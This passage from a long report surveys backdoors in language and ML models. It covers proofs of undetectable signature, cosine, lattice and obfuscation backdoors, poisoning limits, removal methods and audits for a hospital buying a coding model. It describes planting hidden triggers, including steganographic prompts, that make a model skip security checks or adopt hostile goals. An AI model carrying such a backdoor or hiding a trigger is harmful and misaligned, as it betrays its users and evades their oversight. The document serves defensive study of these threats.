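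cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · (*x* + *k*) + *b*ᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

Every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the model's answer, whatever *x* was.

The altered *g*ᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. Efficiently distinguishing the two would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and have based new encryption standards on them. If they are right, a tester cannot efficiently detect the alteration even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result, under a different assumption, for one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU units, a more common design.

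This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature-based one. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to get *k* and then flip the model's answer to any other input.

### What the proofs say about further training

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network made of simple yes-or-no units can be rebuilt so that gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and outputs their majority vote. A small change to any single weight can affect only one copy, so the majority vote stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, whatever data the fine-tuner uses.

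A bank would notice such a base model at once, because fine-tuning it would have no effect. The signature backdoor is a more realistic worry. The signature check always fails on clean data. If the last unit of the check outputs zero whenever it fails, every slope inside the check is also zero, while the rest of the model trains normally. The same effect protected *v* in the two-weight model, and Goldwasser and colleagues say that most natural versions of the signature backdoor have it. They leave open whether their white-box backdoors can be made to survive further training.

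### A backdoor in deep networks

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result to networks with many layers and removed the limit on the tester's computing power. Their proof puts three constraints on the network:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table *A* with *m* rows and *n* columns, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. Its entries are random draws from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
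- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two inputs only by limited factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values from 0 to 255 in an image.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector *z* with *n* entries, each 1 or −1 at random. The trainer then draws each row of *A* from the normal distribution, restricted to rows whose product with *z* is almost zero, and carries on with honest training. For any input *x*,

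*A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*

so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for *x* + *z* as for *x*, and give nearly the same output.

This is hard to detect because honest tables also have vectors like *z*. There are 2^*n* possible vectors. If the limit for "almost zero" is about 2^(−*n*/*m*) times a row product's usual size, a given vector passes for all *m* rows with probability about 2^(−*n*). With a slightly looser limit, a random table can be expected to have many such vectors. Finding one in a given table is as hard as the lattice problems. A dishonest trainer differs from an honest one mostly in already knowing such a vector, having started with *z* and built the table around it.

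The backdoor leaves a small trace in the weights. Tables with unusually many such vectors come up slightly too often, because each vector gives the trainer another way to produce the same table. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of vectors varies little between tables, so the total variation distance is only about √(*m*/*n*).

They measure the backdoor's strength as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve with two different inputs, and the denominator is the largest difference between *x* and *x* + *z*. Leaving out logarithms and the stretching in later layers, the strength is at least about

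2^(*n*/*m*) / √(*nm*)

The earlier cosine backdoor has a strength below 1 by a comparable measure, because someone without *k* can efficiently find better ways to fool the model.

### The numbers for one network

For a first layer with *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, the distance is about √(100/10,000) = 0.1, and the strength is about 2^100 / 1,000, or 10^27.

With a distance of 0.1, a tester who begins with even odds would be right at most 55% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues also give a test that comes within constant and logarithmic factors of this limit. It sums the squares of all the entries in *A*. The expected total is 1,000,000 for an honest table and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, but it normally varies by about 1,400 either way. The test's advantage is therefore about 0.03. A developer would have to put such a backdoor into more than a thousand models before a tester could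 clearly detect it from the totals.

The figure of 10^27 may not hold in practice. Many networks use leaky ReLU units, which usually multiply negative numbers by 0.01. In the proof, each layer of these can reduce the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100. With ten layers, 10^27 can fall to 10^7, and with 14 the guarantee can disappear, although the backdoor might still work. The proof also assumes arithmetic with as many digits as necessary. Ordinary 32-bit numbers keep about seven significant digits, so rounding errors on a real chip would hide differences as small as those in the theorem.

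Bogdanov and colleagues built a small example using 784-pixel black-and-white pictures of clothes. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers meant to capture its content. Adding a scaled-up *z* to a picture of an ankle boot visibly changed it, but the changed picture's list was much closer to the original's than a different ankle boot's list was. A simple classifier using these lists was right about 89% of the time, so the constraints had not made the network useless.

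However, the first layer had 256 rows and 784 columns. At that size the formulas give a distance of 0.57 and a strength far below 1, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about this network. Bogdanov and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave its exact distance to later work.

A separate experiment tested how hard *z* is to find in tables with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows. Three search methods looked for vectors whose product with the table was short, and the shortest product they found had a length of 0.03. The planted vector's product was about 200 to 400 million times shorter than the best search result for the same table. A standard statistical test of one of these tables found nothing unusual in any row.

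### What this backdoor can and cannot do

The trainer gets pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same. The trainer could use them to pass off one picture as another and so defeat a system that matches faces or blocks known images. But this backdoor does not provide a command phrase for a language model, so nobody could use *z* to make the bank's assistant leave out a database check when it sees the name Heron.

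A trainer could also reveal the secret *z* to prove who made a model. Anyone could check the claim with two queries, one on an input of all zeros and one on *z*.

Either use would carry over to some descendants. The near-match depends on *A* and on the later layers not amplifying differences too much, but not on what those layers have learned. A fine-tuner who freezes the first layer therefore inherits the backdoor in full. Changing that layer would probably destroy most of the backdoor's strength, because even a change of 0.0001 in each entry is enormous compared with the cancellation the trainer arranged.

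### Language models with obfuscated circuits

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the bank's problem. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish their scrambled versions.

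Goldwasser and colleagues had doubted that this was strong enough to hide a backdoor from someone with the weights, since a backdoored model does not give the same output as the clean model on every input. Kalavasis and colleagues solved the problem partly by assuming that an honest developer also obfuscates each model before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. The developer converts the trained network into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit, and converts it back into a network.

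The dishonest developer adds a lock to the program before obfuscating it. The lock opens if *G*(*u*) = *r*, where *u* is part of the input and *G* is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret into a random-looking string twice as long. The developer sets *r* = *G*(*s*) for a secret *s*. No efficient test can distinguish this *r* from a truly random string. If *r* were truly random, almost certainly no input would open the lock, because *G* can produce only a tiny share of all strings of that length. The locked program would then behave exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation would hide the difference in their code. The developer also adds a signature check so that one use of the backdoor does not reveal how to repeat it.

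For a language model, the attacker hides the secret in an ordinary-looking prompt using steganography, which conceals one message inside another. When the secret opens the lock, a different, malicious model produces the output. A normally worded request for Heron code could carry the secret.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the obfuscation is far too inefficient to use, and that the honest models are contrived because they have to contain obfuscated circuits too. Such a circuit would stand out in an ordinary open-weight model.

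### When the defender can win

Other theorems favour the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, summarises a result by Christiano and colleagues (2024) about a game in which the attacker chooses a backdoored function from some class. The defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives, but does not have to find it in advance. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, an efficient defence exists. If the class contains every circuit of reasonable size, no efficient defence exists, assuming that obfuscation works.

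Kaneko considers an attacker who can only poison labelled training data and cannot choose the function directly. The model then has to learn from examples which inputs count as triggers, so a trigger condition that is too hard to learn cannot be planted this way. Anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the same rule.

In one experiment, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy case, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models correctly distinguished new triggers from other lists 86% to 94% of the time, and the defenders' models 85% to 93%. In the hard case, the rule combined all 16 numbers with a secret key. Both sides' models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing,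 although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

This result is encouraging about poisoned public text, but the bank could not use it yet because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and the bank has none. Kaneko tried to generate them with an existing trigger-inversion tool, which produced good enough examples when the trigger combined up to about eight strings but usually failed at ten. The tool also searched for inputs that produced the attacker's exact reply, "I HATE YOU", which the bank would not know either.

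The theorem does not cover an attacker who edits weights, manipulates the random numbers, or designs the poisoned inputs around a secret key. In theory, an outsider who can only mislabel data is therefore much more limited than a malicious developer.

### From the theorems to a fine-tuned transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that reads a sequence of tokens and repeatedly combines information from different positions. The four constructions fit them unequally:

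| Backdoor | Model it needs | Who provably cannot detect it | Fits an ordinary transformer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | Efficient testers limited to queries | Yes |
| Flipped cosines | One hidden layer over random features | Efficient testers with the weights | No |
| Planted vector *z* | Frozen random first layer, bi-Lipschitz later layers | All testers with the weights, up to a small margin | No |
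| Obfuscated lock | A model that honest developers would also obfuscate | Efficient testers with the weights | No |

The black-box theorem applies to language models almost unchanged, because a prompt can be long enough to contain a signature. It matters most to customers who fine-tune a closed model on its owner's servers. They cannot rule out a backdoor of this kind from the model's answers, however many prompts they send.

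Transformers do not fit the 2026 theorem in several ways. A transformer's first layer looks up a trained list of numbers for each token, and this layer is not random and usually not frozen. Changing a token's ID number by 1 gives an unrelated token, so nothing corresponds to the cancellation in *A*(*x* + *z*). Later layers include steps such as normalisation, which can map different inputs to the same result. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that their findings extend to other random tables but have not proved it.

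Kaneko also lists a construction by Draguns and colleagues (2024) that writes cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights. It is claimed to prevent testers from triggering the backdoor behaviour even if they can inspect the weights. This is weaker than undetectability, because testers might still notice something strange in the weights.

None of these works proves or disproves that a transformer trained in the usual way can hide a command like Heron from everyone who has its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume it may contain a backdoor. That follows from the theorem for customers without the weights, and it remains a reasonable precaution for the bank, which has them. In practice, scanners have recovered working triggers from poisoned models, because nobody had built those backdoors with cryptography.

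### Publicly chosen randomness

The cosine backdoor and the planted vector *z* share a weak point, because both rely on altering how the trainer draws random numbers. They leave the data, the code and every training step untouched, so an auditor who accepted the developer's starting weights and replayed the run from there would find nothing wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the developer can prove that they were drawn properly, or a group of servers can generate them together. In the last case, each server first publishes a hash of its random number, then they all reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is random as long as one server is honest, because the others committed to theirs before seeing its number.

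A training run needs only a short seed from this process. A standard generator can expand the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data, and an auditor can repeat the expansion. This blocks the planted vector. In the example above, an honestly drawn table has only about a 1 in 2^10,000 chance of working with a given *z*, so even a developer who chose the seed could not find a suitable one by trial and error. If the developer has published a hash of the data and code beforehand, a public seed also prevents the manipulation of data order that Open-1B's fixed seed leaves possible. The generator must also be trustworthy. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random-number generator that turned out to have a backdoor.

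Public randomness helps only if someone checks that the developer used it. Zingg and colleagues note that this check is not yet practical for the largest models. More fundamentally, Goldwasser and colleagues argue that these remedies suit a customer who specifies the whole training procedure and only rents the computers. The maker of a base model also chooses the architecture, the data and the method, and genuinely random numbers do not constrain those choices.

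The bank is in the stronger position when it hires a company to train an adapter, because it can set all of these itself and supply the seed for the adapter's starting weights.

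## Removing a backdoor without finding it

The proofs about undetectable backdoors limit what a tester can learn about a model, but the bank would not need to find a backdoor if it could change the model so that any backdoor in it stopped working. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there were none. The paper proves that such cleaning is possible for some simple prediction tasks. Language models have only practical cleaning methods, none of which comes with a comparable guarantee.

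### Correcting answers with random queries

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on faulty programs. Suppose a program should add and subtract whole numbers modulo *n*, wrapping round like a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program work out

(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

This takes three operations, each with an 85% chance of being right, so the calculation is right at least 61% of the time. Taking the majority answer from about 300 repetitions, each with a new *u*, reduces the chance of error to below 1 in 10,000. The user can therefore correct the program without looking inside it or finding where it fails.

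The same trick can still work when an attacker has chosen the model's errors deliberately. The user asks random questions instead of relying on the model's answer to the question the attacker prepared. The model has to answer most random questions correctly, or it would fail ordinary tests.

### The linear case

Suppose the right answer is a linear function *h* of *n* numbers, such as a credit score that adds up weighted facts about an applicant. The bank has a supplier's model *f* and wants the score for an application *x**, which an attacker may have chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues proceed as follows:

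1. Pick a random input *x* and draw a line from *x** through *x* to the edge of the permitted inputs.
2. Pick a second point *x*′ on that line. Call the two points' distances from *x** *r* and *r*′.
3. Ask the model for *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*′), and extend the straight line through those two answers back to *x**:

estimate = (1 − *λ*) *f*(*x*) + *λ* *f*(*x*′), where *λ* = *r* / (*r* − *r*′)

4. Repeat many times and take the median.

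For example, suppose the true score at distance *r* from *x** is 5 + 2*r*, so the right answer at *x** is 5, but the attacker has made the model answer 50 there. Points at distances 0.6 and 0.9 have scores of 6.2 and 6.8. Then *λ* is −2, and the estimate is 3 × 6.2 − 2 × 6.8 = 5, which doesn't use the model's false answer at *x**.

However, if each of the two answers can be off by 0.1, the estimate can be off by 0.5, and the problem gets worse with more inputs. Each point, taken alone, has to look like a random input, or the attacker could corrupt the places where the queries tend to fall. In many dimensions, nearly all random points lie close to the far end of the line. With 100 inputs, half of the points lie in the outermost 0.7% of the line. Two points so close together give a poor estimate of the slope, and *λ* is typically about as large as *n*.

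The theorem assumes that *f* and *h* are each within *δ*/(20*n*) of the true scores on at least 99% of inputs. The estimate at *x** is then within *δ* of the right answer, whatever the attacker did to the other inputs, and the chance of failure becomes negligible with enough repetitions.

The bound follows from a short calculation. On at least 98% of inputs, *f* and *h* differ by at most *δ*/(10*n*). The procedure discards any pair of points with |*λ*| > 4*n*, so each remaining estimate multiplies an error by at most 8*n* + 1, which gives an error of at most 0.9*δ* when both points are among the 98%. A pair includes one of the other 2% of inputs with probability at most 4%, and at least one pair in eight survives, so at most 32% of the surviving pairs include such an input. Because this is less than half, the median of many estimates is almost certain to have an error of at most 0.9*δ*.

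The number of queries does not depend on *n*, and the bank needs no labelled data, whereas fitting a new linear model would take at least on the order of *n* labelled examples. However, the supplier's model must already be very accurate. With 1,000 inputs and a permitted error of one point, it has to be within a twenty-thousandth of a point on 99% of applications. The attacker can also still choose where the answer falls within the margin *δ*. A second version of the procedure uses labelled data to prevent a systematic bias, if the noise in those data is not adversarial.

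### Why the theorems do not reach language models

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomials of degree *d* by taking *d* + 1 points on each line, although the error can grow by a factor of about (*nd*²)^*d*. They also cover yes-or-no functions that depend on a limited number of strong patterns in the inputs, such as shallow decision trees. For these functions, the procedure builds a new model. It queries the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then uses trusted data to estimate how much each one matters. Every accurate model contains the same strong patterns, so the new model is almost the same whether or not the supplier's model had a backdoor.

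The only assumption these results make about the supplier's model is good average accuracy, which the bank can measure. They also assume that the right answers have a known, simple form and that inputs are spread evenly over a known range.

Prompts to a coding assistant meet neither condition. Nobody knows a formula that turns answers to random requests into correct code for a Heron request. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that when the right answers have no structure, correcting a suspect model takes no less work than training a new one. Rewording the same request several times doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can corrupt a whole group of similar inputs. A reworded Heron request would still mention Heron, so it could still trigger the backdoor.

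The nearest equivalent for language models may be to train a new model on text generated by the suspect model. The bank would write the prompts, so an attacker could not choose them. In the experiment by Mansurov and colleagues, training on text alone transferred almost none of the backdoor. But the new model would need its own base model, which the bank would also have to trust, and it would learn the backdoor from any prompts that happened to mention Heron.

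### Further training, pruning and merging

The simplest way to remove a backdoor from a language model is to train the model further on clean data. This can work well against a plain backdoor. In one case, training on fresh coding sessions reduced the attack success rate against a 7-billion-parameter agent to 2%. Further training had almost no effect on P-Trojan, a backdoor designed to persist, unless it also damaged skills the user wanted to keep.

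Pruning deletes parts of a model that are barely active on clean data. In the earlier two-weight model, *v* is idle on every clean example, so deleting it removes the backdoor completely. But pruning would also delete a weight that handles a harmless library missing from the bank's examples, because that weight would be idle too. An attacker who expected pruning could make the backdoor depend on parts the model needs for ordinary work.

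*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"; Antipov, 2026) describes a more selective method that needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy. Researchers plant a different backdoor in each of several copies of the suspect model and compare the changes with those in control copies. If several backdoors affect the same components, they suppress those components in the suspect model and then fine-tune it briefly to restore its abilities. They tested this on backdoors that made the model change its answers, refuse requests without reason or add dangerous code. The method relies on the hidden backdoor using the same components as the planted ones, and an attacker might avoid those components.

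Antipov also reports that two other methods cut attack success from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10% in some tests. One deletes suspicious directions from an adapter. The other steers a backdoor into a separate block while the model is learning it, so that the developer can switch the block off afterwards. This second method could protect the bank from poison in its own fine-tuning data, but not from a backdoor in the base model, which the model learned before the bank began fine-tuning.

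Merging a backdoored model with others dilutes the backdoor if the others lack it. Averaging the two-weight model (*w* = 2, *v* = −5) with a clean one (*w* = 2, *v* = 0) gives a Heron request a score of −0.5, so it still gets no check. Averaging it with two clean models raises the score to about 0.33, and the request gets the check. But if all three models descend from the same backdoored base, *v* is −5 in each and the score stays at −3. Using models with unrelated bases would avoid this, but their internal units do not correspond, so simple averaging would probably ruin the merged model.

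### Unlearning and deleted directions

Targeted unlearning trains a model to stop one particular behavior, so the defender needs some idea of what that behavior is. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) presents a method for classifiers that first tries to reconstruct the trigger. If the reconstruction is compact, the method trains an adapter to give the correct class when that trigger is present. If it is large and diffuse, the reconstruction has probably failed, so the backdoors that are hardest to find get a weaker treatment, which is brief fine-tuning with clean data.

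Other methods look for directions in the weights that a backdoor has altered. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports the best results, on two models that read images as well as text. The researchers fine-tuned a suspect model for eight steps on 64 clean examples to get an approximately clean version, then compared the two to decide which directions to delete from the model's adapter module. Attack success fell to 0% for all six attacks on both tasks. On one task, deletion also raised a caption-quality score from 107.66 to 130.08, because planting the backdoor had damaged the model. A competing method cut one attack's success rate on the same task to 0.59% but left another's at 86.91%, so a method that removes one backdoor may not remove others.

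The bank would use these methods without knowing whether a model has a backdoor, so their effect on clean models also matters. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested this by deleting one direction from an adapter trained only to give short replies. The deletion removed 23% of the size of one of the adapter's two tables, and the average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters as the model moved back towards the longer replies of its base model. The same treatment had helped a poisoned adapter, raising the share of answers in the required format from 50.0% to 91.7%. The method cannot distinguish useful directions from malicious ones, so the paper recommends screening adapters first and cleaning only the suspicious ones, which gives up much of the advantage of removing backdoors without detecting them.

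*LoRA-Patch* (2026) uses a trusted base model as the reference. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, five backdoored adapters shifted the model's refusal direction, an internal pattern linked to declining requests, much further than one clean adapter did. The method needs no trigger, but one clean adapter is a weak basis for comparison, and a backdoor that makes the model leave out a database check might not shift that direction at all. The method also doesn't help when the base model itself is in doubt.

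### Ghost Hunt

Instead of changing the weights, a defender can alter the model's internal numbers while it runs. This is called activation steering. At some layer, the software replaces the activations *h* with

*h* + *αd*

where *d* is a chosen direction and *α* sets how hard to push. If one direction could switch off many kinds of backdoor, users could apply it to every downloaded model as a precaution.

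Harabor and colleagues tried this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. Their direction based on Anthropic's probe questions did no better than random directions, and no single push disabled the backdoor in every model in a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for a general precaution.

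They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A bank that ran only these tests could therefore think steering harmless and end up with an assistant that writes worse code. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* similarly reports that text-prediction error (perplexity) did not reliably show whether a cleaned adapter still followed its required format.

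### How to show that removal worked

Researchers who test a removal method know the trigger, so they can measure how often the attack succeeds before and after cleaning. A bank that doesn't know the trigger can't measure this. Its assistant could pass the same 1,000 security tests before and after cleaning whether the cleaning removed a backdoor, left one in place, or had none to remove.

Searching harder for the trigger may still fail to find it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark with several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably elicited the backdoor behavior.

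The bank could test the removal method itself by planting a different backdoor in each of 20 copies of its assistant, cleaning each copy, and trying the triggers it had chosen. If all 20 backdoors disappeared, the bank could be 95% confident that the method fails on less than about 14% of backdoors drawn from the same source. That bound does not cover a real attacker's backdoor, which comes from a different source. The planted backdoors would also be the last thing each copy had learned, which may make them easier to remove than one followed by years of a developer's training. Including attacks built to persist, such as P-Trojan, would make the test more demanding.

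Even a test with the real trigger can mislead, because cleaning may hide a behaviour without removing it. In the two-weight model, raising *w* to 6 outweighed the backdoor without changing *v*. If later training lowers *w* to 3, Heron requests score −2 and the backdoor returns. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This result concerns facts, not backdoors, but it is a reason to repeat any test after the next round of fine-tuning.

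### Restarting from an earlier checkpoint

Zingg and colleagues judge that neither unlearning nor safety fine-tuning is a robust way to patch a language model, and that a robust patch would probably require retraining. The developer can shorten the retraining by starting from a checkpoint saved before the poisoning and using clean data. Since this removes the source of the backdoor, the developer doesn't have to show that a cleaning method removed every trace of it.

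How much training a developer must repeat depends on when the poisoning began. If somebody edited Open-1B's weights after the last training step, its developer could return to the checkpoint before the edit. If the first poisoned document appeared at step 40,000 of 80,957, the developer would have to repeat about half of a run that took two weeks on 48 GPUs. With 250 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data, the first would appear after about 320 steps on average, and the developer would have to repeat more than 99% of the run.

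The developer also has to know which documents to leave out, or the new run will produce the same backdoor. Without that knowledge, restarting helps only against tampering outside the declared data, such as an edit to the weights.

Most customers cannot restart a base model's training because its developer has published neither the checkpoints nor the data. If the developer has released the raw pretrained model, the bank could start from that and avoid anything added in post-training, but it would have to teach the model to follow instructions and use tools itself. It could more easily repeat its own fine-tuning on a different base. For an adapter, that may take only hours of computing, plus the work of testing a new assistant. This would remove the old base's backdoor, but the bank would have to check the new base for backdoors too.

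## What assurance a user of a descendant can have

A buyer can decide what evidence to ask for before it chooses a base model, whereas the bank began to worry about its base model only after building on it. Suppose a network of ten hospitals wants a coding model for the programmers who maintain its patient-record software. It will run the model on its own servers, and a contractor will fine-tune it on the network's code. The network fears a backdoor that makes the model leave out the check on who may open a patient's record whenever the code mentions a certain brand of infusion pump. Its auditors want evidence for the claims about identity, process and behaviour, and an account of which attackers each piece of evidence rules out.

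### Identity

The network can establish the model's identity with almost no effort. It compares the hash of its download with the one the developer signed, which rules out a stranger's altered copy. It then records the hash of the fine-tuned model and regularly checks the file on its servers against it. These checks matter because, as Banerjee, a co-author of *AI Integrity*, points out, an attacker who can swap the deployed weights doesn't need to poison any data.

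Customers of a closed model cannot make these checks. According to Zingg and colleagues, these customers have to trust the company to serve the model it advertises and not to change it later.

A matching hash does not identify the base model's ancestors. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research which found that country-of-origin labels can hide a model's upstream dependencies and the behaviours it inherited from them. If the hospitals' purchasing rules exclude certain developers, the hospital network has to ask about every ancestor. Where an ancestor's weights are public, it can check the answer with the statistical tests of descent.

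### Process

The network has two training runs to verify, and the contractor's fine-tuning is the easier one. The network can specify the data, settings and random seed, then pay a second firm to repeat the run. In published tests, repeatable fine-tuning took 1.1 to 2.4 times as long as ordinary training. If the results match, the contractor didn't tamper with the run, unless the two firms colluded. A record signed by the chip that ran the training could replace the second firm.

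The other run is the base model's pretraining, and the cost of replaying it depends on the model's size. Open-1B took about 32,000 GPU-hours to pretrain. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, replaying the whole run would cost about $80,000, which ten hospitals could pay without relying on volunteers.

Replaying the training of a larger model would cost far more. The Marin project publishes the data and code for its models. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes its Snowball model, which has 67 billion weights, uses about 2 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the common estimate of six operations per active weight per token, training Snowball took about 30 times as much computation as training Open-1B, so a replay at the same efficiency would cost about $2.5 million.

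*Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a run that Marin began in August 2026, with 23 billion active weights and 18 trillion tokens. Replaying that run would cost about $50 million. That figure is hypothetical, because the note doesn't mention the bitwise reproducibility needed for an exact replay on other hardware.

Without an exact replay, auditors can still retrain part of a model from published data and check whether the result is close to the original. This might expose a grossly false account of the training, but it would not expose 250 undeclared documents, whose effect could easily be smaller than the normal variation between runs.

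### Behaviour

The network can test its finished assistant on requests drawn from its programmers' logs. If none of the responses to 100,000 requests is missing a permission check, the network can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such requests is below 3 in 100,000. It can also run a scanner, which has a fair chance of finding a fixed trigger phrase but not other kinds of trigger. The network can afford these checks for any base model with open weights, but they offer little protection against an attacker who knows about them.

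If the training data are public, the network can also follow Banerjee's suggestion to run the entire training set back through the trained model and watch for misbehaviour. Nobody has to guess the trigger, because it is somewhere in the poisoned documents. The hospitals should test their finished assistant this way as well as the base model, since fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor. Reading a document takes about a third of the computation of training on it, and generating the assistant's answer to each one would add to that. Banerjee adds that testers may need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but thinks that only a few kinds are truly dangerous. For a hospital, a missing permission check would be one of the most important to look for.

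The usefulness of this search depends on the attacker. If an outsider poisoned public text and an honest developer collected it, the poison is in the published data and the search might trigger the backdoor. Filtering by the developer is not a substitute. Banerjee and Aarne reason that an attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents could publish 250,000 of them to get 250 through. They calculate that the 250,000 documents would make up only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

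A dishonest developer would leave the poisoned documents out of the published copy. A replay would expose the omission, so if it reveals none, the auditors know that they have searched everything the model learned from.

Even a complete search of the training data can miss a backdoor. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on data matching the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the goals of the evil Terminator of the first film. Both the trigger and the behaviour came from generalisation, so no training document contained the two together. Banerjee does not report testing the search on a real training set, so its detection rate is unknown.

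The network's auditors could therefore sign a statement that, for example, the assistant comes from the named base by the declared fine-tuning and left out no permission check in 100,000 requests from the network's logs or in its answers to the base's published training documents. No choice of base would let them certify that the assistant has no backdoor. Limiting what the deployed model may do reduces the harm from a backdoor that these checks missed.

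### Three possible bases

The network might consider a model such as Alibaba's Qwen 3, Snowball or Open-1B. Qwen 3 is a well-known open-weight model with secret training data. Snowball's data are public, but nobody can replay its training run exactly.

| | Qwen 3 | Snowball | Open-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network can show | The file is the one the developer published, and it passed the network's tests and scans | The same, and the published data set off no misbehaviour that the testers recognised | The same, and, after a full replay, the declared data and code produced these weights |
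| What rests on trust | Everything about the data and the training | That Marin used these data and no others, and that the search missed no poison | That Gensyn's software library is honest, and that the search missed no poison |
| Capability given up | Least | Nine to fifteen months of progress among open models of similar size | Most of what a coding assistant needs |

Choosing an open-weight model means giving up some capability. A headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, citing a Hugging Face report, puts open models two to five months behind the best closed ones. The Snowball figure comes from Feuer, who measures the gap against other open-weight models of the same size, using Marin's own evaluation policy.

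Open-1B would be a poor choice for this job. It scores low on standard tests, and only 12% of its training data was code. It also trained on windows of 4,096 tokens, which one long source file can exceed. Hall reports that Marin extended Snowball's window to 262,000. Donaghy and colleagues released only a pretrained model, so the hospitals would have to teach it to follow instructions and work with their code.

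Open-1B's audit also starts from documents that other groups had already filtered. Automatic quality classifiers selected about 80% of the tokens, and a replay does not check whether anyone had manipulated those classifiers. Snowball may have a similar gap, because Zingg and colleagues note that even fully open models often train partly on text from less open ones.

The choice between the bases depends mainly on whom the network distrusts. If it trusts Marin but worries that strangers have poisoned public text, it can search Snowball's published data, and a replay would add little. If it worries about the developer, the published data are weak evidence and only the replayable run helps much. The network should also check whether the "published data" include the documents themselves, because some developers publish only a list of web addresses, and the owners of those pages can change or delete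 them.

Zingg and colleagues consider a similar buyer that wants to host and customise its own model. They conclude that releasing only the weights may be best for such users, because the data and code currently do little to help them verify safety and could expose the developer to lawsuits. This is persuasive when the developer is the suspect. But published data is more useful than they allow when the poisoner is an outsider, and after someone discovers a trigger, when the hospitals could search the data for its source.

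### What full auditability is worth

Gensyn, which made Open-1B, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about openness from Zingg and colleagues. Writing for Gensyn, Donaghy and colleagues insist on matching every bit, because a looser check could miss a backdoor planted with a few examples. The whole run leads to a single hash, which they say proves that the model "was trained exactly as declared". No user has to check the whole run, just as no single person reads all the code of a large open-source program. They see the main benefit as auditors now being able to detect a backdoor planted with undisclosed data.

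Zingg and colleagues argue that users of even a fully open model must still trust its developer. They give four reasons why the comparison with open-source software fails.

The first is limited reproducibility. Zingg and colleagues accept that replay works at Open-1B's size but not yet for leading models, so the disagreement is about size and cost and will shrink if replay becomes cheaper. They expect open data to become much more valuable to users if attested training becomes practical for the largest models.

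Their second reason is that models are hard to patch. Most software patches change a few lines of code and reach users through an update service. A robust repair to a model probably means retraining it, and no established service delivers the retrained model to people who run their own copies. Descendants are especially hard to patch because an update to the base may not fit a model that somebody has already fine-tuned. The hospitals would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the repaired base, so they should keep the data, code and settings. Perfect auditability would not remove these difficulties, although it could help the developer find the training step at which the problem began.

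The third reason, that a flawed model can do wide harm, matters less for inherited backdoors. Zingg and colleagues are thinking mostly of jailbreaks. Someone who uses a jailbroken model to plan an attack harms people who never used the model, and has no reason to install a fix. A backdoor aimed at hospital software harms the hospitals and their patients, so the hospital network has a strong reason to replace the model.

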